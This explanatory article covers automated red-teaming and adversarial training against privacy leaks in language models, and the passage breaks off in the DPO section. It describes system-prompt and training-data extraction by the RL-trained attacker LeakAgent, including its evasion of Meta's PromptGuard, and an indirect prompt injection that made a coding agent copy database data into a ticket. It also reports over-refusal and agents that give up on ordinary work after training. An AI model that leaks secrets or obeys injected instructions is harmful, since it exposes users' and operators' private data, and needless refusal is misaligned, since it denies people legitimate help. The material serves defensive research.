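# Training language models on automatically generated privacy-leaking prompts

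## Private information a model can leak, and the idea of training on attacks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies train these models on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and use them to build chatbots, search assistants and office tools. These products handle a lot of information that someone wants to keep private, including phone numbers in the training text, the operator's instructions, things a user mentions in passing, and the contents of a mailbox. A prompt can sometimes make the model reveal this information.

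One response is to find such prompts before an attacker does and train the model on them. In automated red-teaming, a program writes many prompts and checks which ones make the model reveal something it should withhold. In adversarial training, developers train the model to behave correctly on those prompts. The target model is the model under attack, and the attacker model is the model or search program that writes the attacks. A leaking prompt is an input that has drawn out private information.

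### Four kinds of leak

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its phone number, and it replies with the real number of a person who posted it on a web page years ago. The model has memorised part of its training data, and the leak harms a bystander who may never have used the chatbot. Phone numbers are a standard example of personally identifiable information, which Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, define as any data that can identify a specific individual, alone or in combination. Researchers disagree about how much this kind of leak matters. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that the threat from word-for-word recall of the original training text is overrated, especially for passages that appeared fewer than four times. They worry more about later rounds of training, in which developers train the model repeatedly on a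 smaller dataset that often comes from users.

A model can also leak its system prompt, the operator's hidden text placed before the conversation. An online shop's assistant might have instructions that set out how large a refund to offer before handing a customer to a human, and a customer who gets the assistant to recite them could use them to push for a larger refund. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) warns that exposure lets competitors copy the product and attackers learn about its internal rules. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts semantically equivalent reconstructions as leaks too, because a close paraphrase can do the same damage as a copy. The security organisation OWASP, in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret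 at all, and to keep passwords and other credentials out of it. An operator who follows this sound advice depends less on whether training works.

Personal data supplied in the conversation can leak without any attacker. For example, a user asks an assistant to help schedule her hospital appointments and later asks it to write to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the letter mentions her diagnosis. Such leaks harm the user or whoever she was talking about. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on a benchmark of 4,410 dialogues between two agents and found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one, with more leakage from the more capable models. Many products also store facts about the user between sessions, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that extract these facts, as well as leaks through the reasoning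 text that some models write before they answer.

The last kind involves data that nobody typed into the conversation. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to open files, query databases or send messages. For example, an agent that sorts a user's email might open a message in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the latest bank statement. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack through material the model reads. It harms the user and potentially everyone who has written to that mailbox. Mireshghallah and Li describe a real case in which an attacker put instructions into a ticket that a coding agent would read. The agent had privileged access to a company database, and it copied private data back into the ticket. Such attacks require an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to communicate with the outside.

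Research has covered these risks unevenly. Of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, Mireshghallah and Li found that 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 2.0% with agents. Training on prompts would not prevent some of the incidents in their taxonomy, such as a breach of a provider's chat database, because these incidents do not involve the model's replies.

### Contextual privacy

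An operator who wants a system prompt kept hidden wants it hidden from every user, so the correct behaviour hardly varies. Personal data is harder, because the same disclosure can be right or wrong. For example, a tax authority may ask what someone earns, but a colleague generally does not. Much of this research relies on the account of privacy in Nissenbaum (2004), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, an article about public surveillance. She argued that sharing information should follow the norms of the setting in which it takes place. On this view, privacy requires information to flow appropriately, not necessarily to stay secret. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things one has to specify before judging a disclosure: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes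 (her "transmission principle", for instance in confidence or with consent).

Researchers turn this into tests by holding most of the five fixed and changing one. In an example from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and the person asking about it changes from a consulting specialist to a relative, an employer, a stranger and a journalist. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) uses the example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. The delivery team may have the address after checkout, but another shopper chatting about laptops may not. The retailer's marketing team may not have it either, even though the purchase requires an address.

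Ebead and colleagues simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to get it. In their baseline set-up, the holder always refused when nothing called for the information and the asker had no relevant role, and it always shared with the rightful recipient. It was more prone to wrongful disclosure when a real process needed the data but the wrong person asked, as in the marketing request. Their scoring also shows why training only on attacks is risky, because a holder that always refused would get full marks on every illegitimate request and zero on every legitimate one. Over-refusal, which means declining requests that a model should meet, is the main drawback of this kind of training.

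### The training loop

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. The attacker model writes a batch of prompts.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A scoring program checks the answers for private information and keeps the prompts that drew it out.
4. Developers pair those leaking prompts with the correct behaviour and train the target model on them, usually alongside ordinary requests.
5. The attacker model starts again on the updated target model.

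Leaks are easier to score than most harms because whoever runs the test often planted the secret and can search for it in the answer, though a plain text search will miss paraphrases and translations. Repeating the search for attacks matters because training changes the target model, so prompts that worked last week may reveal little about its current weaknesses. Some attacker models are general-purpose models given suitable instructions, while others, such as LeakAgent, learn from their own successful attacks.

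Step 4 can use any of three training methods. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on pairs of prompts and desired replies to make those replies more probable. For a leaking prompt, the desired reply would withhold the secret but still help with any legitimate part of the request.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. *PrivAct* (2026) applies preference training to contextual privacy.

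In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and a scoring program gives each one a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward can come from a simple check for whether the reply contains the secret, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements of quality or safety.

### The min-max formula

Adversarial training is older than chatbots. It grew up around image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal into one expression. For a training set of *n* examples it comes to:

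$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each pair (*x*, *y*) is an input and its correct answer. The subscript *i* numbers the *n* pairs in the training set, and the sum divided by *n* is the average over them. The attacker changes the input by *δ*, chosen from a permitted set *S*. The loss *L* is large when the model gets the answer wrong. The inner part (max) is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The outer part (min) is the training, which finds parameters that keep even that loss small. In the privacy case, *x* is a prompt, *δ* turns it into an attack, and *y* is the reply the model should give.

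The formula is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the loss is close to zero even for the worst permitted change, no permitted attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of. But this holds only if training finds something close to the worst change. Images are well suited to this search because pixel values vary smoothly, so the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each pixel) shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that there were no much worse changes left to find. Their trained networks still made mistakes. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, and their network for small colour photographs only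 46%.

Text has no such slope to follow, because a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens and there is nothing halfway between one token and another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts 20 tokens long. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, therefore treats the search for malicious instructions as optimisation over a discrete space of texts, where an attacker tries one candidate after another. The set of permitted inputs is also much less clearly defined, since a privacy-leaking prompt can be about anything, while an altered photograph of a cat must still look like the cat.

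So developers approximate the inner maximisation. Some use search programs that edit prompts piece by piece, and others use attacker models that write fluent prompts. In a third approach, continuous adversarial training, the attack shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The attack can then use gradients directly, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this approach as a way to avoid the heavy computation of token-level attacks. However, the shifted embeddings may not correspond to anything a person could type.

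Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use this kind of attack with the loss

$$\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)$$

which is high when the bad reply is more probable than a refusal. The attack pushes it up and training pushes it down, with a further penalty if the model drifts from its original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

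Hu and colleagues argue that training sets cover too little of what people actually write, a problem that a better search for the worst variation on a given prompt would not fix. They point out that a model may refuse an elaborately optimised attack and then comply with the same request in the past tense or in another language. They studied harmful requests, but their argument also applies to private data, so a low leakage rate after training means only that a particular attacker found little.

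### From finding failures to training on them

The loop for language models developed in two stages. First, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one model to find another's failures. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on Gopher. They worked mostly on offensive language but also tested for leaks of private data. They put half a million machine-written questions to the chatbot and flagged any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. This flagged 1,709 replies, or about one in 300. Some were well-known quotations, so the figure measures memorised text and overstates private disclosures. Still, in 821 cases the matching passage occurred exactly once in the training text, which casts doubt on the idea that rarely repeated passages are safe.

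A language model can output real people's contact details that appear in its training data. Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Of the 2,790 distinct numbers, 479 were in the training data, including helplines and real personal mobile numbers. Of the 5,696 email addresses, 749 were in the training data. The proportion was much lower for Social Security numbers, with 32 of 825 distinct numbers in the training data, and all but one of those 32 looked fake.

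The paper also described ways developers might respond to these failures, which it called "blue teaming" and left to future work. Developers could delete the offending training examples or block certain phrases. They could use reinforcement learning or unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the bad reply. They could also train the attacker and the target together, so that each round of fixes is tested by new attacks.

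In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) carried out a version of the joint training at Meta. Both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the attacker began with about 1,700 human-written prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, the target answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, while the target was fine-tuned, with supervision, on its answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. Unlike in the simple loop, the target learned from its own good answers to the attacker's prompts, so a prompt that produced only bad answers did not directly contribute to its training. To get enough good answers in the first round, the researchers temporarily added a safety instruction to the prompts.

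After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on a held-out set of hostile prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the safety reward model, and from 17.2% to 8.0% according to human raters. The human ratings deserve more weight because the same reward model had picked the training data. The attacker also improved at first. Its new prompts drew unsafe answers 29.7% of the time in the first round and 31.9% in the second, but only 10.2% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues stopped there because too few attacks were succeeding to supply another round. Helpfulness scores on the team's own test set fell by 3 to 4%. The safety results cover unsafe content in general, and MART gives no separate result for private information.

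## How leaking prompts are generated and scored

LeakAgent is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that extract private text from other models. *PrivAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the model, which was then also called PrivAgent. The researchers targeted hidden system prompts and passages memorised in training. They have the secret text in both cases, so they can measure how much of it the target model reveals.

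### One round of LeakAgent

The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To attack system prompts, it goes through the same round many times:

1. The researchers give the target model one of 88 system prompts from a public collection. They keep another 58 for testing.
2. The attacker writes a prompt of 15 to 64 tokens. Its own instruction never changes and simply asks it to generate a prompt.
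3. The target answers.
4. A scoring program compares the answer with the system prompt and turns the resemblance into a reward.
5. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the prompts and their rewards to update the attacker.

PPO changes the attacker in small steps, so one lucky result has little effect. The attacker has no access to the target's weights or answers, so it learns about the target only through the reward.

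### Giving credit for partial leaks

The simplest reward would be 1 if the answer matches the secret exactly and 0 otherwise. A prompt that extracted nine sentences of a ten-sentence system prompt would then score 0, the same as one that produced a refusal. An untrained attacker would almost never score 1, and when every reward is 0, PPO has no signal for favoring better prompts, so the search becomes random.

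The reward needs to rise gradually as more of the secret appears. Nie and colleagues rejected comparing embeddings of the system prompt and the answer, which measures how similar they are in meaning, because it gave high scores to answers that revealed little. For example, if the system prompt tells a chatbot to recommend quiet museums and it recommends some, the two texts are about the same thing, but the chatbot has only followed its instructions. They also rejected ROUGE and BLEU, which count shared words and phrases, because these gave too much credit to partial copies.

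They chose word edit distance (WED), the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. On its own, this penalises an answer for any chatter around the secret. LeakAgent therefore slides a window as long as the secret along the answer and keeps the best match. With *u* for the answer, *d* for the secret and vertical bars for length in words, the sliding-window word edit similarity is

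$$\text{SWES}(u,d)=\begin{cases}-\log \text{WED}(u,d) & \text{if } |u|<|d|\\[4pt] \max_i\,\bigl[-\log \text{WED}(u_{i:i+|d|},\,d)\bigr] & \text{if } |u|\ge |d|\end{cases}$$

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, then squeezes this into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\text{SWES}-x_0)}},\qquad k=5,\; x_0=0.6$$

The final reward adds a small term that favours answers of about the same length as the secret:

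$$R=(1-\lambda)\,s+\lambda\,\frac{1}{\bigl|\,|u|-|d|\,\bigr|},\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

These formulas don't work exactly as printed. A perfect copy has an edit distance of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, and an answer of exactly the right length makes the last term divide by zero. Also, if WED is a plain count of edits, an answer with one wrong word gets a similarity of 0.05 and one with two wrong words gets less than 0.01, which would bring back the all-or-nothing reward.

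The distance was almost certainly meant to be a proportion. The August 2025 version of the paper gives an example score of 0.998, which matches the formula if the distance is 10 edits divided by a length of 64 tokens and the logarithm is natural. Such normalisation is common. For example, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text to get a value from 0 to 1. In LeakAgent, the secret is never shorter than the text it is compared with, so the divisor would be the length of the secret.

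If *x* is that proportion, the first two formulas reduce to

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{3}x^{5}}\approx\frac{1}{1+20x^{5}}$$

This gives a perfect copy a similarity of 1 and removes the problem with the logarithm. The length term is still undefined when the lengths are equal. Capping it at 1, its value when the lengths differ by one word, would fix this, but the paper doesn't give a rule.

Here is an example with a harmless ten-word system prompt: "Recommend three quiet museums near the hotel and mention prices."

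| Target's answer | Edits in best window | *x* | Similarity *s* | Reward *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words of preamble, then an exact copy | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Four words of preamble, then a copy with three words changed | 3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| The first five words only | 5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| A 14-word paraphrase that shares no words with the original | 10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

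The similarity changes fastest around the middle and passes 0.5 when about 55% of the words are wrong. An attacker that has started to extract fragments can therefore raise its score a lot by extracting more, but it gains almost nothing by correcting the last few words. That seems reasonable for training an attacker. The paraphrase in the last row is more worrying, because it can reveal everything an operator wanted to hide and still score about as low as a refusal.

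### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

A language model that always receives the same instruction tends to start its answers the same way, and the opening words constrain the rest. To make the attacker try different openings, LeakAgent raises the temperature for the first few tokens. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and picks it with probability

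$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose one token scores two points higher than another. The model picks the higher-scoring token about 7.4 times as often at a temperature *T* of 1, but only about 1.6 times as often at a temperature of 4. After the opening, LeakAgent returns to a normal temperature to keep the rest of the prompt coherent. The paper also describes lowering the temperature as rewards improve, though the printed rule depends only on the token's position. In tests, a fixed temperature led to similar final results but slower training.

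A second problem is that once the attacker finds a prompt that works, it can keep earning rewards by repeating it, which is useless to developers who want varied training examples. (Nie and colleagues later fine-tuned a model on LeakAgent's prompts.) LeakAgent therefore stores every prompt that has earned more than 0.9 and gives a 0.2 bonus to new prompts that don't resemble the stored ones. Without the bonus, the average similarity on the test prompts fell by about 10%, so variety also seems to help the attacker find better attacks.

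LeakAgent measures the novelty of prompts with the same word-based similarity it uses to score leaks. Two prompts that use the same trick in different words would both count as new, so a large collection of prompts could cover fewer strategies than its size suggests.

### How much LeakAgent extracted

Nie and colleagues tested the five best prompts from each method by sending each one ten times to every target with each of the 58 test system prompts. They kept the highest similarity from each set of ten and averaged the results. They compared LeakAgent with PromptFuzz, which mutates existing prompts; GPT-4o-mini, prompted to refine its attacks step by step; and 11 handwritten prompts.

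| Target model | LeakAgent | PromptFuzz | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.718 | 0.252 | 0.615 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.706 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.806 | 0.660 | 0.568 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.599 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.392 | 0.498 | 0.311 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.512 | 0.489 |

These are similarity scores, so 0.718 doesn't mean the attack recovered 72% of the system prompts. Only the best of ten answers counts, so the scores measure what a persistent attacker could get, not what a typical attempt reveals.

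LeakAgent did best on five of the six targets. Its lead over fuzzing on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.718 to 0.252, is the most extreme result in the table. On that target, the prompted model came second, and fuzzing did worse than the handwritten prompts. Fuzzing scored slightly higher than LeakAgent on Llama-3.1-70B, and the methods barely differed on Claude 3 Haiku.

LeakAgent also had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the measure used to test it. When the researchers checked the results with ROUGE, which LeakAgent had not trained on, it still led on Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.716 against 0.611 for the prompted model.

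The prompts also worked on products whose system prompts the researchers had never seen. They sent prompts developed against GPT-4o to 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and judged by eye whether each answer was the real system prompt. By that standard, LeakAgent succeeded on all 12 and the prompted model on 11. With PromptGuard, Meta's filter for malicious prompts, in front of the applications, LeakAgent still succeeded on all 12, while the handwritten, fuzzed and prompted attacks all failed. Filters that recognise familiar attacks may therefore offer little protection against an attacker that learns new ones.

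Training the attacker is unreliable, though. Nie and colleagues report that results depend on the random starting point and that some runs fail altogether.

### Extracting training data in two stages

Training data is much harder to extract than a system prompt. A system prompt is one short text in the target model's context, whereas a training set contains millions of documents, most of which the target can't reproduce. If the researchers picked a document at random and rewarded the attacker for extracting it, the target would probably never have memorised it.

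LeakAgent therefore works in two stages. In the first, the attacker searches broadly, and a database lookup checks whether the target's output matches any part of the training data, to identify passages the target seems to have memorised. In the second, the researchers choose one of those passages and train the attacker to recover as much of it as possible, using the reward described above. Because the attacker would otherwise get no reward early on, they also start it from an instruction built on strings of repeated symbols, which are known to make models output memorised text.

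The target was OLMo, an open model with published training data. Each method could send 20,000 queries. Two fixed prompts from earlier research produced text matching the training data in 0.04% and 0.1% of queries, and LeakAgent's starting instruction alone did so in 0.1%. The first stage raised this rate to 0.2%, and the full method raised it to 5.9%, or about 1,180 matches.

Many of the matches behind the jump from 0.2% to 5.9% could come from the same few documents, because the second stage deliberately targets passages that the attacker has already found. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods extracted only a tiny part of the training data. The attack prompts were often random strings of tokens, and the extracted text that the paper shows is documentation for Amazon's cloud services, not personal data. The experiment shows that an attacker can learn to extract memorised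 text, but it gives little indication of how much personal information such an attacker would find.

### Other ways to generate attacks

LeakAgent needs only the target's answers, plus a set of known secrets to train on. Other generators make different demands.

| Generator | Access it needs | Queries and other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, such as PLeak | The weights of the target or of a local substitute | Most of the work happens on the local model, so the target may receive few queries |
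| Fuzzing, such as PromptFuzz | The target's answers | Every mutated prompt needs a query to score it, and the search needs good starting prompts |
| Prompted attacker | The target's answers | Every revision needs a query and a call to the attacker model, but there is no training |
| Trained attacker, such as LeakAgent | The target's answers | Many queries during training, then few, because the attacker can reuse what it has learned |

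Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which token changes would make the secret more likely to appear. PLeak, which uses this method, scored only 0.084 on Llama-3.1-8B, far below the results in its own paper. Nie and colleagues suspect that the newer target models explain the difference. The low score is not enough to conclude that gradients don't help.

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can run the search on a different model and hope that the prompts also work on the target. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes PLeak as doing this with a local "shadow" model. In the GPT Store test, prompts PLeak developed on Llama-3.1-8B worked on only two of the 12 applications.

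Fuzzing comes from software testing, where programs feed altered inputs to other software until something breaks. To find leaking prompts, fuzzing uses a language model to rewrite a set of starting prompts and keeps the versions that score best. Nie and colleagues argue that this wastes queries because the changes are chosen largely at random. Their results only partly support the argument, because fuzzing did well on Llama-3.1-70B.

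A prompted attacker is a general-purpose model that looks at previous attempts and writes a better one. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses one to read simulated conversations between agents and revise the attacks. This approach is easy to set up and improves as soon as a stronger model comes out. But the attacker's weights don't change, so anything it learns has to be passed along as text.

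Nie and colleagues gave every method they compared the same query limit, and the methods that relied only on the model's answers all took four to six hours to train and test. A developer testing a single model may therefore choose a method based less on running time than on whether there is a known secret to score against.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from NVIDIA for training an attacker model. The user states any goal in plain language, such as getting a model to send data to an outside address. A large language model then writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for deciding whether an attack has succeeded. The attacker, a version of Qwen3-8B, trains on 36,220 inputs built from these materials.

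The attacker's reward is lowest for output that contains no usable attack, slightly higher for a proper attack that fails, and highest for one that succeeds. Extracting only half a secret brings no extra reward. This coarse reward can work because the untrained model, given such detailed instructions, already writes some successful attacks, so training starts with a mixture of successes and failures. The trained versions were more effective than the original model, including on goals that were not used in training.

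### Confirming that a leak is real

The most dependable way to confirm a leak is to plant the secret in the model's training data. Pappu and colleagues invented 100 file paths that appeared to contain people's names and put each one in about 15 of a coding model's training examples. If the model later produced one of these paths, it had probably come from those examples.

A model's output can match a training example by coincidence. If a line of code ends with an open bracket, any competent model will close it, whether or not it trained on that line. Pappu and colleagues therefore excluded very short targets and used a control model that had not trained on the test examples. They counted an example as memorised only if the trained model's output was within a normalised edit distance of 0.1 of the original and the control model's was not. Ideally, each example would have its own control model,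 trained with only that example left out, but this would take far too much compute, so they used one control model throughout.

Someone testing a finished product from outside cannot plant a secret in it. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* instead uses published system prompts that other people extracted from commercial coding assistants. The researchers build simulated assistants around these prompts, attack the simulations, and compare the answers with the known prompts. The published prompts may differ from the ones the companies actually use.

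Once there is a reference text, a program has to decide whether the answer reveals it. If the planted sentence is "Dana's number is 555-0142", an exact text search will find a verbatim copy and ignore an invented number, but it will miss the real number if the target spells out the digits as words. A program that looks for anything shaped like a phone number will wrongly flag every number that the target makes up. The Gopher chatbot, for example, probably made up most of the phone numbers that Perez and colleagues collected.

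Similarity scores can be too high or too low. If the target answers "Dana's number is 555-0199" and only the phone number is wrong, LeakAgent's formula still gives a similarity of 0.98 because three of the four words are right, even though the number is the only private part of the sentence. A correct answer in completely different words could score close to zero. *YESciEval* (2025), a paper on evaluating scientific answers, notes the same weakness in word error rate, a related measure that heavily penalises sentences with the same meaning but a different word order.

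Comparing meanings instead of words handles paraphrases better, and some evidence supports this approach. *Reconstruct Your Previous Conversations!* (2024) tested attacks that recover earlier parts of a conversation. In its examples, semantic similarity to the original was 0.91 for an attack that human annotators called successful, 0.55 for a partial leak and 0.07 for a failure. This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' complaint that harmless answers get high scores when compared using embeddings, but the two may involve different kinds of failure. A chatbot that refuses to repeat a conversation writes something unrelated to it, whereas one that obeys its system prompt without reciting it stays on the same subject.

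The choice of measure can decide whether a defence appears to work. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) tested a defence for systems that retrieve documents before answering. In one set-up, the outputs had an average semantic similarity of 0.714 to the sensitive passages but scored only 0.039 on BLEU-1, which counts shared single words. Much of the content appears to have leaked if judged by semantic similarity, but almost none if judged by BLEU-1. Neither score measures whether the outputs contained the private facts, which matters most when the defence works by replacing facts.

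### Where judge models go wrong

When there is no reference text, or when a leak could take many forms, researchers often use another model to decide whether a leak occurred. Some use guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe content. Others give a general-purpose model a description of what counts as a leak, an approach known as LLM-as-a-judge.

In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well these evaluators agree. They used 55 attack strategies to write 25,000 prompts asking for 70 types of personal information about 50 people, and collected 125,000 answers from five target models. The evaluators often disagreed, and the guard models differed widely in how many answers they rated as safe.

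Some errors came from a lack of ability. In one case, an evaluator misread an encoded answer that a simple decoding program could have translated. Other evaluators were distracted by a generally harmful tone or a weak refusal and did not focus on whether the answer contained private information.

Evaluators also disagreed about what counts as a leak. Some call it a disclosure when a model includes a person's details in a fictional story, or explains how to look up an address without giving it, and others don't. An answer can also redact the details but still confirm that a specific person has a certain kind of record. A more capable judge wouldn't settle these cases, because someone first has to decide what the test should count.

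Nakka and colleagues then compared the evaluators with human labels on a sample of 350 answers, of which people had marked 218 as disclosures. They reported simple agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

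| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote of five judge models | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best judge model (Qwen3-8B) | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

Labelling every answer a disclosure would have agreed with people 62% of the time, and the vote of 12 guard models did worse than that. The best judge model also did much better alone than all five did by voting. If evaluators make the same mistakes, adding more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

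Nakka and colleagues propose PrivacyEvalClaw, an agent that can consult guard models, decode text, search for personal details and ask follow-up questions before it decides. With Qwen3.5-27B, it beat the best single judge by less than one percentage point, despite its 33 tools. The stronger underlying model brought a larger gain. In the paper's main test, another language model strongly preferred the agent's full reports to those of simpler versions without tools, but much of that preference was for the agent's process. When only outcomes were compared, the full agent lost to a version without guard models more often than it won.

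The people named in the prompts came from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, but as far as Nakka and colleagues know, the emails didn't contain the personal details that the prompts asked for. A label of "disclosure" therefore doesn't establish that a detail is true, since the target may have made up something plausible.

This matters more when the judge also supplies the reward. An attacker rewarded whenever the target produces a phone number can learn to make the target invent numbers, and the developers would end up with a large set of prompts labelled as leaking that reveal no real data. Padmakumar and colleagues reduce this risk, at least when they measure success. For goals that the attacker has not seen in training, they replace the judge with separate detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, so an attack that merely exploits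 the judge's errors is less likely to count.

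## How leaking prompts become training examples

A leaking prompt shows developers what the target model did wrong, but to turn it into a training example, they also have to specify what the model should have done. They can write the correct reply themselves, mark one of two replies as better, or score whatever the model writes.

Suppose Mara Ellis has a wedding list at a homeware shop, and an employee tells the shop's AI assistant to answer the day's messages. A man who has bought Mara a lamp asks when it will arrive. He also asks for her address and makes up a reason why the courier needs it from him. The assistant, which can read Mara's record, replies that the lamp will arrive on Thursday at 14 Larch Lane.

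The man was entitled to the date but not the address. A scoring program finds the address in the reply, and the developers save everything the assistant had in its context just before it answered. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with longer exchanges. It cuts each conversation just before the first leak and trains from that point, which avoids simulating the whole exchange again.

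The saved conversation can become any of four kinds of training example.

| Training example | What the developers add to the saved conversation |
|---|---|
| (a) Fixed refusal | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| (b) Useful answer | "The lamp will arrive on Thursday. I can't share the delivery address." |
| (c) Preference pair | Preferred: the answer in (b). Rejected: "The lamp will arrive on Thursday at 14 Larch Lane." |
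| (d) Reward | No reply, only a program that gives 1 to replies with the date and without the address, and 0 to all others |

### Writing the correct reply

The fixed refusal and the useful answer both use supervised fine-tuning, with the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the saved conversation and *y* is the desired reply of *T* tokens. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with parameters *θ*, assigns to token *y<sub>t</sub>* given the tokens before it.

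In the useful answer, a full stop follows "Thursday". The leaking model might give that full stop a probability of only 0.2, because it is likely to continue with "at 14 Larch Lane" instead. The full stop then adds 1.61 to the loss. Training calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. Once the full stop has a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.22.

A fixed refusal is the easiest target to produce, and Nie and colleagues used one for every attack on hidden system prompts. But it teaches the model to refuse without teaching it to separate the date from the address. Because the target reply never changes, the model can reach a low loss by refusing whenever a prompt contains a surface cue such as the word "address". Mara might then get a refusal when she asks which address the shop has on file.

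The useful answer makes this shortcut less effective, because the model has to read the record to find the date. Ge and colleagues filtered their training data with the same aim. For example, a flat refusal to write a tweet accusing someone of drug use scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so they left it out. They kept a reply that scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. It told someone asking how to avoid taxes that this was illegal and suggested lawful ways to save.

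Useful answers take longer to write, but developers can automate the work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, study indirect prompt injection. They record what an agent does on a task without the attack, then train the agent to do the same when the attack is present. In Mara's case, the developers would delete the request for the address and record the reply about Thursday. This works well for planted instructions, which an agent should ignore, but a person who has asked for an address should probably be told no.

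Even with better replies, supervised training gives the model no feedback on the mistakes it would make itself, because it practises on prepared text. He and colleagues think this helps explain why their agents became worse at ordinary work. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before supervised training and 15 to 16% afterwards, depending on the set of attacks. They suggest that an agent trained this way may learn to give up whenever it reads something phrased as an order, even in a harmless document.

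### Ranking two replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for training on preference pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) gives its loss as

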